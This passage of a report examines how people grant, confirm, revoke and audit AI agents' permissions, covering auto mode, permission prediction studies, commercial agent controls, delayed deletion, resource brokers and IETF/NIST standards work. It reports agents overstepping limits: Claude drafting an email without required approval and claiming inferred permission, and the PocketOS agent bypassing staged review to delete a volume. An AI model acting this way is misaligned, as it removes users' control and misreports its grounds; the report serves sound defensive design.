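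The user can't easily correct such a mistake because she may never learn that the model made a decision. She can at least read and change a written rule. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but says it may be a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

Few people seem to be that careful, and later figures favour the model. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

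All these figures come from coding, but an update to the announcement, dated 22 October 2026, says auto mode will become the default in most Claude apps on three of Anthropic's plans. The coding figures don't show whether a model judges consent equally well for someone's email and shopping. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions and blocked 59.6% of overreach when they approved each action themselves, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but people may be better reviewers when they understand the request and haven't already seen 50 others.

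### Predicting a user's decisions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict whether a user would let an agent share a piece of her data with a tool. They gave 205 people in the United States 20 requests each to decide on, in areas such as health, travel and finance. For each item of data, participants could always share it, share it once, refuse once or never share it. Five of the 20 requests included data that the task didn't need.

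The prediction combined two methods. A language model received the user's earlier decisions, age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, added predictions based on people who had made similar choices.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. A program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time, because that is how often participants agreed to share. With no earlier decisions to learn from, the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than that program would have been, though it shared far less data against users' wishes. A history of one to four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

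These results cover only the "always" and "never" answers, 7,563 decisions from 181 people. Participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%, so more than half of their answers applied to only one occasion. Like the people who chose "ask" in Yan's study, they often didn't want to commit themselves. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their system could predict these one-time answers.

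Wrong approvals can be harder to undo than wrong refusals. The system wrongly approved 15.2% of the requests that users had refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. A wrong refusal may interrupt the task, but the user can correct it. If the agent shares the user's passport number with a malicious tool, the user can't get it back. When the system decided only the requests it was confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time, but these were just 25.9% of all requests, and the user had to decide the rest.

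Users' decisions about sensitive data were often the hardest to predict. For payment details, the system was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that users would have allowed. For employment details and travel history, it approved 28.6% of the requests that users had refused.

A system that learns to predict a user's data-sharing choices, even perfectly, will copy the user's mistakes and overshare. Participants agreed to share data that a task didn't need about 38% of the time when they recognised it wasn't needed, and about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was.

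A system that asks people about themselves still needs their past decisions. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models information about 1,000 participants in five privacy studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models saw people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes and sometimes their demographics, but none of their earlier choices. The best model matched 40.4% of individual answers. That figure isn't comparable with 85.1% because most questions had four or five possible answers. However, the information about people improved the models' accuracy by only a few points.

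### The choices that products offer

Users can make only the choices a product offers them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary by user, and tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026.

None of the 21 reviewed proposals combined little work for the user with precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. A user who made a poor choice at the start of a long task would be stuck with it.

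The commercial agents tended either to ask constantly or to give the user little say:

- **ChatGPT's chat mode** asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance.
- **ChatGPT's agent mode**, which controls a remote browser, had no permission policy that a user could set. The agent freely used Gmail, which required permission in chat mode.
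- **Claude** had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic.
- **Claude Cowork** didn't let users withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the access, but an old one still had it if the user reopened it.
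- **Codex** let users turn model review on and off, but only for all tools at once.

These products change quickly. Like the browser the researchers tested, OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, and it has site-by-site permissions. If it is the tested browser's successor, users have gained some control over where the agent goes. They still couldn't use a list of sites to let the agent read their mail but not send any.

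Claude's unrequested draft matters little, since a draft goes nowhere until someone sends it. The larger problem is that the user had chosen to approve such actions herself, and the product let a model decide instead. Her only stricter option was to block the tool.

### Making the choices easier

A precise permission system protects people only if they can and do make the choices it depends on. PAuth works out which payments to permit from the user's words, and asks the user about every call it blocks. If users approved 40% of those calls, the rate at which Yan's per-action group approved overreach, about 250 of the 634 calls that PAuth blocked in its test would go through. The rate could be much lower for payments to strangers, but the test didn't measure it. Confirmation on a separate device can stop an agent from approving its own request, but the user may still approve the request without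 reading it.

A limit that needs no approval at the time of the action avoids this problem. The invented shop's `orders:read` token can't buy a gift card, even if its owner clicks through every prompt. She decides once, when she grants the token, and her task determines the right answer, since an agent that fetches invoices has no reason to buy anything. Yan's standing rules required a much harder decision, which was whether an assistant should ever be allowed to spend money.

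That favours giving the agent narrow access by default for each task and asking the user only about exceptions. Users also seem to take more interest in some questions than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a better one, not because they see a danger, but they do appear to read the plans.

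Standing rules could also become narrower with use. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow those automatically while still asking about anyone new. The user would then be judging a specific case she already knows. Yan also recommends showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions would trigger prompts and roughly how often. Neither idea has been tested with users, and an agent that had misled someone into several approvals could use the first idea to make its access permanent.

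## Confirmation, undo, expiry and records

Even well-chosen limits leave some risk, because an agent allowed to place orders can still place the wrong one. While the agent works, a service can ask the user to confirm certain actions, or delay them to give her time to object. Afterwards, she needs a way to end the agent's access, and perhaps a record of what it did.

### Which actions to confirm

People who see too many prompts stop reading them, so a service should prompt only for the few actions that are hard to reverse or that give someone new access. At the invented shop, these would include buying a gift card, publishing a wish list and changing the account's email address. Putting paper in the basket wouldn't need a prompt, because the user can take it out. A prompt also makes sense only if the task might require the action. If the user asked for invoices, the shop should refuse a gift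 card purchase rather than prompt her to approve it.

A service can also combine many decisions into one review. Abdelwahab describes how Railway does this with "staged changes". If someone adds a service, edits a setting or removes a database, nothing happens until that person has seen a list of the changes and chosen to deploy them. They can discard individual changes first. Railway's own agent has to stage every destructive operation this way, but the PocketOS agent bypassed the review by calling the API directly.

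### A prompt that the agent can't answer

If a confirmation appears in the browser that the agent controls, the agent can click "approve" itself. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the IETF, therefore state that an agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient. The approval has to go through the authorization server, which can reach the user by another route. The draft suggests a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). At the shop, it could work like this:

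1. The agent tries to buy a $50 gift card. The shop's authorization server decides that this needs the user's confirmation.
2. The agent's program asks the server to contact her.
3. The server sends a notification to an app on her phone, which shows the item, the price and the recipient.
4. She approves or refuses in the app. The agent never sees the credentials she uses there.
5. If she approves, the server issues a token for the purchase.

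The shop should write the text shown on the phone from its own record of the pending order, because a misled agent could describe the gift card as printer paper. The shop also has to tie her approval to those details, or the agent could get approval for $50 and then spend $500. Kasselman and colleagues recommend "transaction tokens" for a similar problem that arises when a company's own programs pass a request to one another. A token can include the amount, and changing the amount makes the token invalid.

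In CIBA, the client starts the process, and the draft acknowledges that this suits agents poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task.

A phone prompt doesn't help if the agent can operate the phone or answer the same prompt on the user's computer. The user may also approve without reading. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this with a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has a password triggers repeated phone prompts until the owner approves one. An agent that keeps retrying by mistake could wear the user down in the same way. The shop could prevent this by treating one refusal as final for the rest of the task.

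The post also warns about elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. An agent could use it to ask for her password and then log in as her. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

### Railway's delayed deletion

Until April 2026, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted in the dashboard, but immediately erased one deleted through the API. People mostly used the dashboard and agents mostly used the API, so an agent's mistaken deletion was less likely to be reversible.

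Since the PocketOS deletion, both routes have the 48-hour delay, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab describes the company's approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

A delay works only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday, as happened at PocketOS, the 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, too soon for a company that finds the problem on Monday morning. The service should therefore notify the owner immediately, and use another channel besides email if the agent can delete messages from the mailbox. It also shouldn't let the agent cut the delay short, for example by emptying a trash folder.

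Delaying deletion is a problem when people need data removed quickly. Someone who uploads a passport scan by mistake doesn't want it to stay online for two more days. The service can hide the file at once and erase it later, but a copy stays on its servers until then.

How much a delay helps depends on the action:

| Action | What the user can do during a delay | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|
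| Delete a saved list | Cancel the deletion | The list is gone unless the shop has a copy |
| Buy a gift card | Cancel before the shop issues the code | Anyone with the code can spend it |
| Change the delivery address | Reject the change | Parcels may go to the wrong address |
| Send a message | Stop it before it leaves | The recipient can read and copy it |
| Read a saved address | Very little, because the agent can't continue without the answer | The agent and the company that runs its model have the address |

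Once a stranger has read a bank statement, no undo feature can reverse the disclosure. An email service could hold each message for a minute before sending it, but this would help only if the user happened to be watching, and holding messages for a day would make email useless for most conversations. Disclosure therefore has to be prevented in advance, by limiting what the agent can read and to whom it can send messages.

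### Ending the agent's access

If the agent has its own token or session, the user can cancel it and stay logged in. If they share a session, ending it logs her out too. On a site that offers only a login, she can give the agent its own session by signing in separately in the agent's browser profile, and later log out there.

Canceling a token doesn't always stop it immediately. Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways for a service to check one. With some tokens, the service asks the authorization server whether the token is active, so it can learn about a cancellation at the next request. With others, the service verifies the token's signature, which is convenient, but the service can't tell from this check whether the user has canceled the token. If a user cancels a one-hour token after five minutes, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time could accept it for another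 55 minutes.

Short lifetimes reduce this gap, and the draft presents them as an alternative to explicit revocation. Services can also subscribe to security notices through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework. When a notice reports that someone has revoked a session, the service should end its own session for that agent and discard any stored tokens. The draft requires services to apply such changes "without undue delay" but doesn't set a time limit.

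### Keys, webhooks and accounts that the agent created

Canceling the agent's token doesn't remove any API key, webhook or account at another company that the agent created during the task.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* proposes controlling such resources from the moment the agent obtains them. A program called a broker sits between the agent and the provider:

1. The agent asks for a resource, such as a rented server. The broker checks the request against the task's limits and sets aside any money needed.
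2. The broker sends the order and receives the server and its credentials. It keeps them in quarantine, where the agent can't use them.
3. The broker asks the provider what the server can actually do, instead of relying on the description in the order.
4. It checks those abilities, together with everything else the agent has already acquired, against the limits.
5. If they pass, the broker activates the server and gives the agent a reference to it. The broker keeps the credentials.
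6. The agent sends each later use through the broker, which checks that the permission still holds.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks. A payment check alone would approve the server, but the broker would keep it in quarantine. In another example, an agent allowed one helper program signs up for four under different names. A spending limit can't catch this because the programs are free, but the broker traces all four to the same owner and counts them together.

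The broker also records which resource came from which. If the user withdraws the original permission, the broker cuts off everything that depends on it, including a key the agent created from an account it had opened earlier. The paper calls this fencing. Fencing stops the agent from using a server, but the server may still exist and cost money until someone deletes it at the provider.

A refund may also leave the credential working, so the broker tracks payment, delivery and permission separately. The agent's claim to have deleted the resource isn't enough, so the broker counts it as active until there is reliable evidence that nobody can still use it.

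The researchers tested their rules on 60 scripted sequences covering five kinds of resource. The broker accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected it to Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Because the researchers wrote both the rules and the unsafe sequences, these results mainly confirm that the broker follows its rules. They don't show how often real agents acquire too much access or how often the broker would interfere with useful work.

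The paper also proves several safety properties, assuming that every acquisition and later use of a resource goes through the broker and that providers accurately report what their resources can do. But an agent in a logged-in browser can add an SSH key to an account without going through the broker. The reference software is also far from finished. When an agent uses an activated resource, the software's final step records the approved action without carrying it out.

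In a simpler version, a website could record which grant created each key, webhook and approved application. When the grant ends, the site could list them and ask the user which to keep. Deleting them all automatically would be risky, because the user may have wanted the agent to set up a webhook that keeps running after the task.

On sites without such a list, the user should end the agent's access first, because an agent that is still logged in could create a new key as soon as she deletes the old one. She can then remove the keys, webhooks and applications that she doesn't recognise. She needs to deal with accounts at other companies separately, since those companies won't know that the agent's task is over.

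### A log entry that names the agent

NIST's post says that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates them, so that logs can show whether an agent or its user took an action. This is especially important for financial transactions and health information, where services often need non-repudiation, meaning proof that prevents whoever took an action from later denying it.

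The draft by Kasselman and colleagues gives each agent exactly one identifier and a credential that proves the agent controls it. When the agent acts for a user, its access token identifies the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in the `sub` field. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so planted text can't get the model to reveal them.

With this information, the shop could record the order for paper like this:

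```
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:32:08Z",
  "user": "customer-4821",
  "agent": "errand-agent-17",
  "grant": "grant-093",
  "action": "place order",
  "details": "paper, $24, to 12 Mill Lane",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "request": "req-77120"
}
```

Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents of an audit record, which include most of these fields, any assessment of risk that affected the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. The list doesn't include a grant number, but adding one lets the shop look up the limits that applied, such as the $30 maximum. The draft requires tamper-evident logs, in which any later change leaves a trace. It also advises services to log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself.

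Surapani and colleagues argue that it should be possible to trace each important action to a person, check it against what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all of this. If the user disputes the paper order, the entry above shows that her agent placed it and that the shop considered it within the grant, but not why the agent chose that paper. To find out why, an investigator would need the agent's own records and could use the request number to match them with the shop's.

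A separate identity helps only if the agent uses it. NIST notes that a company has little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent, and may struggle to tell the agent from a person if the consumer has shared her password.

### Published standards, drafts and proposals

Much of the technology for these controls already exists in general standards, and Kasselman and colleagues mostly explain how to combine them for agents. The parts written specifically for agents are still IETF drafts, which can change or disappear before they become standards. For example, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a self-submitted first version. It proposes combining several OAuth extensions so that a service can see evidence of the user's consent even when one agent passes work to another.

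| Specification | Status | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests | Published IETF standards | Limited tokens and detailed permissions |
| CIBA | Published OpenID specification | Confirmation on a separate device |
| Shared Signals Framework | Published OpenID specification | Notices that access has ended |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF working group draft | Approval tied to one transaction |
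| Framework by Kasselman and colleagues | IETF working group draft | Agent identifiers, confirmation and logs |
| Framework by Liu and colleagues | Individual proposal | Evidence of consent across several agents |

In September 2026, the IETF's status page showed that a working group had adopted the framework by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with the group's own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

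The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that publishes login standards, has studied agent identity but hasn't issued a standard for it. Its white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), describes the tools available for today's agents and sets out an agenda for the remaining problems. The group behind the paper brings together specialists in AI and identity to identify use cases and gaps in existing standards. Its charter, on the Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page, doesn't allow it to develop protocols, which it must leave to other working groups.

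NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in February. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on how to audit agents and limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference session page *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the responses, but the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as "soliciting comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".) NIST has yet to draft a project description, and the page does not specify whether the result will be a working demonstration or something else.

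Most of this work suits companies that run their own agents and can issue identities to them. For consumers, NIST's post points to the FIDO Alliance, which is looking at ways to give an agent its own login credential linked to the user's identity. The post says this work is still in its early phases, and that people will probably keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.
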